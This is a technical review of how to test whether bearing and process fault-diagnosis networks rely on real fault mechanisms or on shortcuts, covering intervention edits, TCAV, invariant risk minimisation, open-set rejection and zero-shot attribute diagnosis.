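The table gives the expected outputs of four hypothetical models. One uses impacts at 3.054 times the shaft frequency, as the fault mechanism requires. The other three use, respectively, a spectral line near 76 Hz, the energy of the ringing, and some trace that identifies the individual bearing. The added impacts have the same total energy in every case.

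| Edit | Mechanism | Line near 76 Hz | Ringing energy | Bearing identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, impacts added at 76.4 Hz | Outer ring | Outer ring | Outer ring | Healthy |
| Faulty, rhythm removed | Not outer ring | Not outer ring | Outer ring | Outer ring |
| Healthy, impacts added at 85 Hz | Not outer ring | Not outer ring | Outer ring | Healthy |
| Healthy at 900 rpm, impacts added at 45.8 Hz | Outer ring | Not outer ring | Outer ring | Healthy |

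No single edit distinguishes all four models, but each model gives a different pattern of answers across the edits. The model that uses ringing energy would pass most physical tests, because a real crack adds ringing at any speed. Only edits that separate the ringing from its rhythm reveal that the model relies on ringing energy.

Real networks will rarely fit one column. A tester can learn more by gradually strengthening the added impacts and noting the strength at which the diagnosis changes. If impacts at 85 Hz have to be much stronger than those at 76.4 Hz to produce "outer ring", the network relies at least partly on the impacts' repetition rate.

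The test also depends on the length of the signal the model receives. In *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities*, Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues (2026) cut the Paderborn recordings into windows of 256 samples, or 4 milliseconds. At 1,500 rpm an outer-ring crack causes an impact every 838 samples, so no window can contain two. Their ensemble of networks still separated healthy from faulty windows with 86% accuracy. The ensemble must have done this without using the impact rate, so changing that rate from 76.4 to 85 Hz would hardly affect its results.

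The network in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* predicts a fault's characteristic frequency from 1,024 samples with an error of about 6 Hz. It might measure the spacing of the impacts, or it might recognise the fault type and speed and output the frequency that usually goes with them. If a tester changed the spacing so that the impacts repeated at 85 Hz, a network that measured spacing would raise its prediction to match.

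### Concept activation vectors

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp simulated their impacts for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a trained network is sensitive to the concept "ringing that repeats at BPFO". Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), comes from image recognition, where researchers used it to ask whether stripes matter when a network identifies a zebra. It has five steps:

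1. Simulate 200 positive examples with impacts at BPFO for the given speed, and 200 negative examples with impacts at a random rate. Vary the ringing, strength, decay, noise and starting time in both sets.
2. Feed all the examples to the trained network and record its activations, the internal values in the layer before the output.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the positive examples, is the concept activation vector.
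4. For each real recording x of fault c, compute how the network's score F_c for that fault would change if the activations moved slightly along v.
5. Report the share of recordings for which the score would rise.

If ∇F_c(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations and 𝒳 the set of recordings, the result is

$$\text{TCAV}_c = \frac{\big|\{x\in\mathcal X:\ \nabla F_c(x)\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|\mathcal X|}$$

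They trained five types of network to distinguish healthy bearings from inner-ring and outer-ring faults in the CWRU and Paderborn data. For each speed and fault type, they scored 100 recordings and averaged the results over ten sets of simulated examples. The method assumes that a linear classifier can separate the positive examples from the negative ones. Only ResNet and DenseNet clearly met this condition. The other three networks also classified the CWRU data well, and ResNet and DenseNet tended to be less accurate on the Paderborn data, so a network can classify well without representing the concept in this form.

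On the CWRU data, DenseNet scored higher than ResNet at every speed and for both faults, although the two were almost equally accurate. Decker and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer DenseNet, but they didn't test whether it would do better on a new machine. On artificial damage from Paderborn, most scores were around 50% or well below, so the networks evidently relied on other patterns. On real damage, DenseNet scored about 80% for outer-ring faults and much lower for inner-ring faults. It detected 89% of the outer-ring recordings and 60% of the inner-ring ones.

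This last match is suggestive, but it rests on two fault types in one network. In addition, the simulated impacts all have the same strength, so they lack the side peaks that a real inner-ring crack produces. A network that had learned to use those peaks might respond weakly to the simulated inner-ring concept.

The score also counts only the direction of each response, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. If the network's last step is a weighted sum and F_c is taken before conversion to a probability, the gradient is the same for every recording. Each vector then gives either 0% or 100%, so an average of 80% means that eight of the ten vectors gave 100%, not that the network used the concept in 80% of the recordings.

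TCAV is closer to an attribution than to an intervention test. It uses the simulated signals only to find a direction inside the network, and its score is based on how the output responds to an infinitesimal step in that direction. The resulting activations may not match those of any real or edited recording. Adding the same simulated impacts to healthy recordings and checking whether the diagnosis changed would have tested the networks more directly.

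### Signals that no machine has produced

A network may respond to an edited recording because the recording is unusual rather than because of the factor the tester changed. Alavi and colleagues used an optimiser to alter real windows until the predicted fault probability reached 25%, 50% or 75%, while keeping the changes small. This worked for all 500 windows in each of six settings, with average changes of about 16% to 29% of the signals' standard deviation. They warn that the altered signals may be closer to adversarial perturbations, which are changes tailored to mislead a classifier, than to real borderline faults. They did not check the envelope spectra at the fault frequencies.

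The four edits avoid the worst of this problem because bearing physics determines them, not a search for whatever changes the output. A tester can also measure how much the editing itself affects the diagnosis. Converting a recording to an envelope spectrum and back, with no other change, should not alter the diagnosis. Impacts at 85 Hz are about as artificial as impacts at 76.4 Hz, so if the network responds differently to them, the editing is unlikely to be the cause. If the network gives the same answer to both, the result is less clear, because the network may not use the impact rate or may not respond to either signal as it would to a real one.

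### From the crack to the sensor

Simulated impacts also leave out the path that vibration takes through the bearing, the housing and the sensor mounting. Brito and colleagues found that this matters when they trained networks on simulated faults and tested them on real ones. The networks did worst when the simulation used no real recordings. Adding the simulated faults to real healthy recordings from the same machine worked much better. With 15 such recordings, accuracy reached 98.1% on a bearing that ran until its outer ring failed, the same as training on real faults. On gears and on the test bench, where technicians had taken the equipment apart between tests, simulated faults gave 92.5% and 95.5%, compared with 98.9% and 99.8% for real faults.

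These results suggest that simple impacts added to a real background resemble real faults enough to be useful in a test. But the healthy recording supplies only the machine's ordinary vibration. It does not show how the machine would transmit the impact of a ball hitting a crack, and Brito and colleagues let the tester choose the ringing frequency arbitrarily. A network that had learned to respond to ringing at 3,400 Hz might miss impacts that ring at 5,000 Hz and still detect a real crack by its rhythm. A failed test is therefore evidence against the network only if the ringing is realistic. The tester could take the ringing from a real fault on the same machine, or strike the housing with a hammer and record the response.

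### Factors that nobody listed

An intervention test covers only the factors its author thought of, and the author may also misjudge what caused a change. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, study this problem in data pipelines, not machines. Their example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a failed database join replaces their activity with zeros, even though their behaviour has not changed.

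They compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score after such a change. One method reweights old labelled data on the assumption that the population has changed. Its average error was 0.01 when users' behaviour had changed and 0.16 when the join had failed. The other method assumes that only the recorded values have changed. Its average error was 0.41 when behaviour had changed and 0.05 when the join had failed. In each case, the method with the wrong assumption did worse than assuming the score had stayed the same.

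Bearing signals can be ambiguous in the same way. High-frequency vibration may weaken because the shaft is turning more slowly and the impacts are gentler, or because the sensor has come loose. A tester would imitate the slower shaft by changing the rate and strength of the impacts, and the loose sensor by filtering the whole recording. A network that passes one of these tests might still fail the other.

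Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the running pipeline and reproducing the changes that actually occur, instead of relying on a list drawn up in advance. For a machine, this would mean logging repairs, sensor replacements and speed changes, then imitating each on labelled recordings. This covers only the changes that someone logs. Testing on bearings kept out of training, as Vieira and colleagues did in their fixed-model experiment, also covers differences between bearings that nobody has named, but many factors differ at once. If the model fails, the tester has to guess which difference was responsible, but can then edit that one factor and see whether the diagnosis changes.

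## Do models trained to learn causal features learn fault mechanisms?

Besides using intervention tests to examine networks after training, researchers have tried to train networks to rely on the fault, mainly through domain generalisation. They train a model on several operating conditions or machines, called domains, so that it works on one it has never seen. Unlike domain adaptation, this uses no recordings from the new domain.

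Causal versions of domain generalisation also assume that a feature comes from the fault if it predicts the fault equally well in all training domains. The reasoning is that a crack should produce its effects on every machine, while the hum of a nearby pump may coincide with the fault on one machine but not on another. But a shortcut can also predict the fault equally well in every domain, and a real symptom may predict it better in some domains than in others.

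### The invariance condition

Let g(X) be the features that a network computes from a signal X, and let E be the domain, a combination of machine M and operating condition C. The invariance condition is

$$P\big(Y=y \mid g(X)=z,\, E=e\big) = P\big(Y=y \mid g(X)=z,\, E=e'\big)$$

for every fault y, every pair of training domains e and e′, and every feature value z that occurs in both. The best-known method based on this idea is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM looks for features g and one classifier w that is the best possible classifier for those features in every domain at once:

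$$\min_{g,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ g)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here R_e is the average loss in domain e. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove that, for common loss functions, such a classifier exists exactly when the average value of Y for given features is the same in all domains. With only two possible labels, this is equivalent to the invariance condition.

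The idea comes from invariant causal prediction. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) explains that this approach assumes the target's direct causes always produce it in the same way, while other parts of the system may change. In diagnosis, however, the features are effects of the fault, and what they imply also depends on how common the fault is. The peak at BPFO, the outer-ring fault frequency, in the earlier example therefore fails the invariance condition, because it meant a 95% probability of a crack in the training data but only 15% in a factory where cracks were rare.

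Other methods require P(g(X) | Y, E) to be the same in every domain, so that a given fault always produces the same distribution of features. This condition suits diagnosis better because it still holds when a fault becomes rarer. Domain-adversarial methods often make P(g(X) | E) the same, without regard to the fault. A feature that detects cracks cannot satisfy this second condition if cracks are more common in some domains than in others.

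### Learning from several machines

The Causal Consistency Network of Li and colleagues is designed to generalise from several machines at once, and it learns features for machines and operating conditions jointly. If the invariance condition covers both, it becomes

$$P\big(Y \mid g(X),\, M=m,\, C=c\big) = P\big(Y \mid g(X),\, M=m',\, C=c'\big)$$

This is much harder to satisfy than invariance to speed on one machine. In the Paderborn bearing, the outer-ring line is at 3.05 times the shaft frequency and the inner-ring line at 4.95 times, at any speed. Suppose a second training machine has a bearing with twelve balls, each with a diameter 18% of the pitch diameter. By the BPFO formula, its outer-ring line is at 4.92 times the shaft frequency, within 1% of the first machine's inner-ring line. A line near 4.9 times the shaft frequency therefore indicates a cracked inner ring on the first machine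 but a cracked outer ring on the second.

A network that isn't given the bearing geometry must tell the two faults apart some other way. One physically sound option is to use the side peaks around an inner-ring line, whose spacing equals the shaft frequency on both machines. The network might also use impact strength, which can distinguish damaged from healthy bearings but is a poor guide to which ring is damaged. Training on several machines makes the network less likely to memorise one bearing's geometry, but does not determine which of the remaining features it will use.

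### Separating the fault from the machine

*Deep causal factorization network* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides a network's features into two parts. The "causal" part, Z_c, should represent the fault the same way on every machine, and the "non-causal" part, Z_n, should represent whatever is specific to the domain. According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Cyclostationarity-enhanced multi-source domain generalization with mixture-of-experts for rolling bearing fault diagnosis*, Jia's team added Z_n because modelling only the causal factors left too much spurious correlation.

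The method uses a fault classifier F and a domain classifier D. F learns to name the fault from Z_c, while D learns to name the domain from Z_n. The training also swaps the inputs and makes both classifiers as uncertain as possible, by maximising

$$H\big(D(Z_c)\big) + H\big(F(Z_n)\big),\qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

The entropy H measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the possible answers. With three training machines, H is 0 if D gives one machine all the probability and ln 3 (about 1.10) if D gives each machine a probability of one third. When both terms are at their maximum, D cannot identify the machine from the causal part, and F cannot identify the fault from the non-causal part.

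High entropy shows only that these classifiers cannot extract the information. The features may still contain it, and another classifier could find it. For example, the features that Han and colleagues trained to work across operating conditions still separated by condition.

Jia and colleagues also require the causal factors to be consistent across domains and to have independent dimensions. Independence is a strange requirement for symptoms, because a fault produces several of them together. In the simulation by Vieira and colleagues, if half the recordings are faulty, any two of the three fault features have a correlation of 0.36 only because they respond to the same fault. Penalizing dependence would push a network to merge such features or drop some of them, even if the dropped ones would have made the diagnosis more accurate.

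### Related methods and newer variants

*Whitening-Net* (2022) combines a "causal loss" with a structure meant to suppress domain information. According to Zhang and colleagues, this structure normalises the network's internal signals, which roughly means rescaling them to a standard average and spread. Rescaling can compensate for a more sensitive sensor, but it can also weaken fault evidence, because wear along a raceway increases the overall strength of the vibration.

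*CIS2N* (2024), a method for gearboxes, takes pairs of recordings with the same fault from different domains and penalises the sum of the absolute differences between their features. This penalty is less strict than full invariance because it favours solutions in which a few features change and the rest stay the same. The paper calls the two recordings an "intervened pair", but unlike recordings in a true intervention test, they may differ in several factors at once, including the gear, the noise and the sensor mounting. Like the Deep Causal Factorization Network, CIS2N also tries to make the features independent of each other.

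More recent methods add other training techniques. *Causal Meta-Learning Framework* (2026) separates causal from domain-related features and simulates unseen conditions during training. *A Domain Generalization Method for Fault Diagnosis*, by Qi, Luo and colleagues, combines causal learning with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case within a set of possible data distributions.

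Zhang and colleagues build more of the physics into the network's input. They divide the vibration signal into frequency bands and calculate how strongly each band's energy rises and falls at different rates. An attention module then learns which bands matter for the diagnosis. The rate of impacts from a crack appears directly in this input, so the network does not have to learn to extract it from the raw waveform. The team chose this approach partly because other methods can learn spurious features shared by the training domains.

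### A shortcut that never varies

An example from Kamath and colleagues, adapted here to bearings, shows how IRM is meant to work and how a shared shortcut can make it fail. Half the bearings are cracked. The network receives two clues, each indicating either "cracked" or "healthy". The first is a peak at BPFO, which is wrong in 25% of recordings on every machine. The second is the noise pattern of a sensor that the laboratory usually fits to damaged bearings, which is wrong in 10% of recordings on the first machine and 20% on the second.

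Ordinary training produces a network that always follows the sensor pattern, because that pattern is a more reliable clue than the peak on both machines. The network is then wrong 90% of the time on a new machine where the sensor is misleading 90% of the time. IRM produces a network that ignores the sensor pattern, because the probability of a crack given that pattern differs between the first two machines (90% on one and 80% on the other). This network relies on the peak instead and is wrong 25% of the time on every machine, including the new one.

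Now suppose the laboratory follows its practice with the same consistency on both machines, so that the sensor is misleading in 10% of recordings on each. A factory that buys the network uses its sensors without regard to damage. The table gives the probability of a crack for each combination of clues.

| Clues pointing to a crack | Both laboratory machines | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Peak and sensor | 96.4% | 75% |
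| Sensor only | 75% | 25% |
| Peak only | 25% | 75% |
| Neither | 3.6% | 25% |

The probabilities are identical on the two laboratory machines, so the invariance condition holds for each clue alone and for the two together. IRM chooses the invariant features with the lowest training loss, so it uses both clues. The predicted label always agrees with the sensor, so it is wrong 10% of the time in the laboratory but 50% of the time in the factory. A network that used only the peak would be wrong 25% of the time in both places.

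The sensor clue also satisfies the two alternative conditions, because its distribution is the same on the two machines, both overall and within each fault class. The Deep Causal Factorization Network's training criteria would even favor putting the clue in the causal part, because the clue helps identify the fault, which excludes it from the non-causal part, and does not help identify the machine.

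More laboratory machines would not help if the same practice applied to all of them, but dividing the recordings differently might. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026), a study of object detection in images, argues that a few coarse domain labels leave some non-causal factors in place. Its method splits the data into finer domains, each made up mostly of vehicles that share one such factor, and then trains the network to ignore differences between the domains. An engineer could similarly treat each sensor as a separate domain. This would expose the sensor clue because 10% of the recordings break the laboratory's rule. Without those exceptions, every cracked bearing would have one sensor and every healthy bearing the other, and no division of the data could separate the sensor's influence from the crack's.

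### Too few domains

A shortcut can pass the invariance test even when each of its parts varies between machines, because the variations can cancel out. Suppose two features have equal random noise and no connection with the physics of the fault. The table shows their average values in recordings of cracked bearings. The averages for healthy bearings are the same size but have the opposite sign.

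| | Feature a | Feature b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A network trained on the first two machines could use a + b, which predicts the fault equally well on both. On the third machine, the sum gives the wrong answer more than half the time. If the third machine had been in the training set, the invariance condition would have ruled out every weighted combination of a and b, including a + b.

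Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model in which the signal is a linear mixture of invariant and environmental features. The label's relation to an environmental feature can change between domains. With unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features. If there are not, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

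Researchers usually have few domains. The Paderborn recordings cover four operating conditions, so if each is a domain, the theorem guarantees success only when at most three environmental features exist. If one condition is kept for testing, the limit is two. Housing resonance, sensor position, temperature, lubrication and background noise could easily exceed either number. The theorem does not determine how many environmental features real bearing signals contain, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more of them than there are training domains.

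When the signal is a non-linear function of its underlying features, even extra domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can closely match the best invariant predictor on the training domains but behave like an ordinarily trained one on domains that are sufficiently different. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed in those domains, the predictor's accuracy is almost zero. An engineer could not detect this failure by checking invariance on the training data. The proof shows that such predictors exist, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

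IRM is also hard to compute, so practitioners use a simpler version that checks only whether scaling the network's output up or down would reduce the loss in any domain. Kamath and colleagues show that this version can fail even with infinitely many training domains. In one example, the first clue is misleading 10% of the time in both training and testing, while the second is misleading 20% or 25% of the time in training and 90% in testing. The test loss is 0.18 for the properly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the simplified IRM. All three assign the same labels here, so the failure affects only their confidence.

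Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM. Their theorems do not directly cover methods based on entropy or normalisation, such as the Deep Causal Factorization Network and Whitening-Net. But those methods also can exclude a feature only if it reveals differences between their training domains, so they could fail to exclude a combination like a + b.

### Symptoms that change with speed

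The invariance condition can also rule out good evidence. Han and colleagues note that speed changes the frequencies in a vibration signal, while load mainly affects its amplitude. Suppose a network trains on data from the Paderborn bearing at 1,500 and 900 rpm, and one of its features is the frequency of the tallest peak in the envelope spectrum. In a spectrum with a value every 4 Hz, an outer-ring crack at 1,500 rpm and an inner-ring crack at 900 rpm both produce a peak at 76 Hz. If no other fault produces a peak there, the probability that it comes from an outer-ring crack is 100% at 1,500 rpm and 0% at 900 rpm, so the feature fails the condition.

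The cracks produce this feature, and it distinguishes the two faults perfectly at either speed, but it fails the invariance condition. It would not fit into either part of the Deep Causal Factorization Network. The frequency helps identify the fault, so the non-causal part should not contain it. A peak near 46 Hz occurs only at 900 rpm and one near 124 Hz only at 1,500 rpm, so the frequency also helps identify the speed, and the causal part should not contain it either.

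Dividing the frequency by the shaft speed solves the problem, but the network then needs to know the speed. Han and colleagues gave their network only vibration signals, because the operating condition is typically unknown in practice. A network could learn to infer the speed from the vibration, but a penalty on information about the operating condition might discourage this.

Some recent work accepts that strict invariance discards too much useful information. *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis* argues that discarding information about the condition can hurt performance when a new condition is very different from those in training. Its method learns both invariant and condition-specific features from vibration, motor current and sound. Ren, Gan and Yu (2026), in *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Generalization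 Fault Diagnosis*, argue that domain-specific characteristics help to correct the provisional labels a network assigns to unlabelled recordings. But a network allowed to keep condition-specific features may also keep condition-specific shortcuts. Telling the two apart requires something other than invariance, such as physical knowledge of how a symptom should vary with speed.

### What the papers offer as evidence

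Most of the evidence for these methods is their accuracy on domains that were not in the training data. *Causal Meta-Learning Framework* reports average accuracies of 95.30% on component-level datasets and 94.82% on system-level ones. Jia and colleagues compare their method with others on public, laboratory and simulated bearing data.

A machine that was not in the training data is a much harder test than a new recording of a familiar bearing. The leakage experiments showed how much a network can gain by recognising individual bearings. A different machine removes that advantage and also changes the geometry, housing, mounting and often the sensor. *Whitening-Net* reports that its network can generalise to other machines even when the working conditions and bearing types differ completely from those in training. Such a result is good evidence against many shortcuts. If a network also does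 well on simulated signals that contain only noise and the effects of a fault, it cannot be relying on a laboratory's choice of sensor.

The difficulty of a test depends on what differs between training and testing. In one test in the benchmark by Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, networks are trained on three Paderborn operating conditions and tested on the fourth. In another, they are tested on four bearings that were not in training. The second test prevents a network from recognising bearings from training, but all the recordings come from one rig. With four classes and four test bearings, the score for each class may also depend on a single bearing.

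Results can also vary with a network's random starting weights. Knap and colleagues found this with several of their deep-learning results, so they repeated the training with three different seeds.

High accuracy on a new machine supports a causal method only if ordinary training does worse on the same test. In 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared ordinary training with eight domain generalisation methods on seven image datasets. No method clearly beat ordinary training, which reached an average accuracy of 67.0%. The study also found that how researchers choose the final version of a model significantly affects its score. If they choose the version that is most accurate on the test machine, that machine no longer counts as unseen.

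*Domain generalization for cross-domain fault diagnosis* (Zio, 2024) provides a broad benchmark for fault diagnosis, comparing existing methods on eight public datasets and two new ones. It also discusses the limitations of current methods and publishes code for testing others in a common framework. This makes it easier to test whether a causal method beats ordinary training. But even a consistent advantage could come from broader training data, stronger regularisation, or a shortcut that works on all ten datasets.

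Explanations of the trained networks could help, but *A prompt-guided domain generalization network with post-hoc interpretability for mechanical fault diagnosis* (Ju, Chen and colleagues) says that domain generalisation methods generally lack them, which makes it hard to identify the physical causes behind a diagnosis. *Whitening-Net* does interpret its network, and says its results "proved" an ability to mine causal mechanisms. Accuracy and a heat map cannot prove that, because a network that relied on the sensor clue could also score well on new machines from the same laboratory.

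Zhang and colleagues present their attention scores as a way to locate the causal frequency bands. But their training includes a penalty that concentrates attention on a few bands, so a sharp pattern is partly a product of the penalty and would appear even if the selected bands carried pump noise. A high score for the band in which a housing resonates also does not show that the network used the rate of the impacts.

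The edits described earlier would test these networks more directly. If a network labels a healthy recording "outer ring" whether the added impacts repeat at 76.4 Hz or 85 Hz, the causal training has probably not taught it to use the impact rate. Testing an ordinarily trained network on the same edited recordings would show whether the causal training made a difference.

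## What can a model say about a fault it has never seen?

A classifier with a fixed list of faults can only label a new fault as one of those on the list. Its output is usually a set of probabilities that add up to 100%, so a high probability means only that one label fits better than the others.

If a network mislabels a fault it was not trained on, an attribution method will explain the wrong label. For example, if a network trained only on ring faults labels a cracked ball "outer ring", the heat map may well highlight BPFO, the outer-ring fault frequency, because damaged balls often produce a spectral line there too. The map could be faithful to the network, and an engineer would find it convincing, even though the outer ring is undamaged. The engineer has no correct map to compare it with, because that would require a network trained on the ball fault, and there are no labelled recordings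 to train one.

Two kinds of model can handle a new fault better. An open-set model can classify the fault as belonging to no known type. A zero-shot model can identify it from a written description, without any recordings of it.

### Rejecting unfamiliar recordings

Open-set methods commonly measure how far a recording lies from the known faults in the space of a network's features. Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, use a simple rule of this kind. Their network learns a centre for each known fault and a scale σ for how widely its recordings scatter. For a new recording, d₁ is the distance to the nearest centre and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The model rejects the recording as unknown if

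$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} > 0.3 \quad\text{or}\quad d_1 > 3\sigma$$

where σ belongs to the nearest fault. The first condition catches recordings that lie between two known faults, and the second catches those that lie far from all of them.

In the invented example below, the nearest centre is always that of outer-ring damage, with σ = 0.8, so the second limit is 2.4.

| Recording | d₁ | d₂ | d₁/d₂ | Answer |
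|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outer-ring crack | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.10 | Outer ring |
| Cracks in both rings | 2.2 | 6.0 | 0.37 | Unknown |
| Broken cage | 2.6 | 10.0 | 0.26 | Unknown |
| Cracked ball with a strong line at BPFO | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.20 | Outer ring |

The rule fails in the last row. The network's features for the cracked ball resemble those for outer-ring damage, so the model diagnoses outer-ring damage without warning.

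The 3σ limit comes from the normal distribution, where a single measurement lies more than three standard deviations from the mean about 0.3% of the time. A distance calculated from several features exceeds the limit more often. If the features were independent and each had a standard deviation of σ, the limit would wrongly reject 1.1% of known faults with two features and 91% with sixteen. The network learns σ during training, so σ may not equal the features' actual standard deviation, and the real rate of false rejections has to be measured.

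Zhu and colleagues chose the ratio of 0.3 after comparing several values on three of their test tasks. Lower values rejected too many known faults, and values above 0.4 accepted too many unknown ones. But those tasks included labelled examples of the unknown faults, which an engineer would not have.

Some faults also produce ordinary data. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* gives the example of a rain gauge blocked by dust, which reports zero rainfall, the most common correct reading in most places. No rule that flags unfamiliar data could detect this fault from one reading.

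When a model correctly rejects a fault as unknown, the engineer learns not to trust the known fault names but gets no proposed mechanism to check. Residuals (the differences between measurements and the predictions of a model of normal behaviour) may still help to locate the fault.

### Describing a fault by its attributes

Zero-shot diagnosis uses fault attributes, which are properties that experts write down and that several fault types can share. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Domain Shift via Knowledge Space Sharing*, credit Feng and Zhao with introducing the approach to industrial faults. The model learns to predict each attribute from recordings of the faults in its training data. It then predicts the attributes of a new recording and picks the fault whose description fits best, which may be a fault with no recordings in the training data.

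The usual test case is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The plant consists of a reactor, a condenser, a vapour-liquid separator, a recycle compressor and a product stripper. The data contain 41 measured variables, such as temperatures and pressures, and 11 manipulated variables, which the control system sets. The standard dataset covers normal operation and 21 faults. Researchers have given language models written definitions of these faults, as in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026).

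Zhao and colleagues described 14 of the faults and normal operation using 18 attributes. The table shows six of these attributes for four of the faults. Its entries follow from the fault descriptions, and a 1 means the fault has the attribute. The last column gives invented predictions for one recording. The model has training data for faults 4, 5 and 14, but only a description of fault 15.

| Attribute | Fault 4: reactor cooling water temperature, step | Fault 5: condenser cooling water temperature, step | Fault 14: reactor cooling water valve, sticking | Fault 15: condenser cooling water valve, sticking | Prediction |
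|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the reactor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| At the condenser | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cooling water temperature changed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Related to a valve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Step change | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sticking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Total difference from the prediction** | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 | |

The last row gives the sum of the absolute differences between each description and the prediction. Fault 15 has the smallest total, so the model diagnoses a sticking valve at the condenser, a fault that was not in its training data. This diagnosis depends on the predicted location. If the model had predicted 0.6 for the reactor and 0.4 for the condenser, the totals would have been 1.6 for fault 14 and 2.0 for fault 15, and the model would have chosen fault 14, which was in its training data.

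### The bias towards seen faults

Models often make this mistake when a test includes both seen and unseen faults, because they had training samples only for the seen ones. Zhao and colleagues designed knowledge space sharing (KSS) to counter this bias.

The first part of KSS generates artificial samples of the unseen faults. A network splits each real sample into one group of features per attribute. To imitate fault 15, it would start with a sample of fault 14, which has the most similar description. It would then replace the location features with those from a fault at the condenser and rebuild a sample from the combined features.

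The second part decides whether a test sample belongs to a seen fault. It trains attribute predictors on real and artificial samples, then fits a probability distribution to the predicted attributes of each seen fault. The less likely a sample is under fault j's distribution, the higher its score I (the negative log-likelihood). The boundary for fault j is

$$l_j = \min\big(\max I_j,\ \min I_u\big)$$

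where I_j are the scores of fault j's own samples and I_u the scores of the unseen faults' descriptions. The boundary takes in all of fault j's samples unless it would then reach the description of an unseen fault, in which case it shrinks. If a sample lies outside every boundary, a separate classifier chooses among the unseen faults. There is a shortcut for clear cases: a sample whose predicted attributes exactly match a seen fault's description gets that name at once.

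The team split the 15 states at random five times, each time using 12 for training and leaving three unseen. They trained on 480 samples of each seen state and tested on 800 of every state. The table compares KSS with two earlier methods that generate samples from attributes, a variational autoencoder (CVAE) and a generative adversarial network (FAGAN). Each cell gives accuracy on seen states, then on unseen states. Guessing would give about 7%.

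| Unseen states | CVAE | FAGAN | KSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults 1, 7, 15 | 59.1% / 25.0% | 53.6% / 0.0% | 50.3% / 48.6% |
| Faults 2, 10 and normal operation | 69.4% / 30.1% | 61.8% / 0.0% | 55.0% / 49.3% |
| Faults 3, 6, 14 | 73.0% / 12.8% | 63.3% / 2.1% | 59.0% / 42.3% |
| Faults 1, 6, 10 | 61.8% / 29.8% | 61.9% / 0.2% | 50.7% / 70.5% |
| Faults 4, 8, 11 | 57.5% / 0.8% | 58.4% / 0.5% | 51.4% / 33.6% |

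FAGAN was more accurate than KSS on the seen states in every split, but it hardly ever recognised an unseen state, while KSS recognised far more of them. A test on seen faults alone would therefore have favoured FAGAN. The second split is artificial, since any real plant would have recordings of normal operation.

These faults are hard to tell apart even with training data. A random forest trained on 480 real samples of every fault reached a harmonic mean of 67.0% between seen and unseen accuracy on the first split, compared with 49.4% for KSS. When the team repeated that split with data from five simulation runs of each fault, KSS's accuracy rose to 62.8% on seen states but fell from 48.6% to 36.8% on unseen ones. They suggest that the test samples were more varied and that realistic artificial samples were harder to generate.

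*From Seen to Unseen* (2025) is newer than KSS and reports better results than other advanced methods at naming unseen faults and predicting attributes, based on tests on a simulation and two real industrial test platforms. *Zero-Shot Fault Diagnosis in Manufacturing Processes via Attribute Co-Occurrence Relationships* adds information about which attributes tend to occur together, and tests its method on Tennessee Eastman and fuel rod manufacturing.

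### What does a predicted attribute show?

An engineer can separately test each attribute that the model predicts before it names a fault. If the model predicts a sticking valve at the condenser, a technician can check by moving that valve. If it moves freely but the valve at the reactor sticks, the model identified the right type of fault but the wrong location. An engineer could not tell this from the fault's name alone. Researchers can also score each attribute separately, whereas the KSS results above are based only on the final names.

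A model may predict an attribute correctly from the wrong evidence. Of the 15 states, only faults 14 and 15 involve sticking. In the first split, fault 15 is unseen, so every training sample labelled "sticking" comes from fault 14, which affects the valve at the reactor. "Sticking" and "sticking at the reactor" therefore fit the training labels equally well, and a predictor that has learned "sticking at the reactor" will score perfectly on the seen faults.

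*Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (2021) describes a similar confusion in a model that matches vibration spectra to written fault descriptions. A spectrum with BPFO features scored highly for queries about outer-ring damage, but also for queries about cables and sensors. The paper suggests that some training recordings labelled as cable or sensor faults also contained unannotated signs of outer-ring damage.

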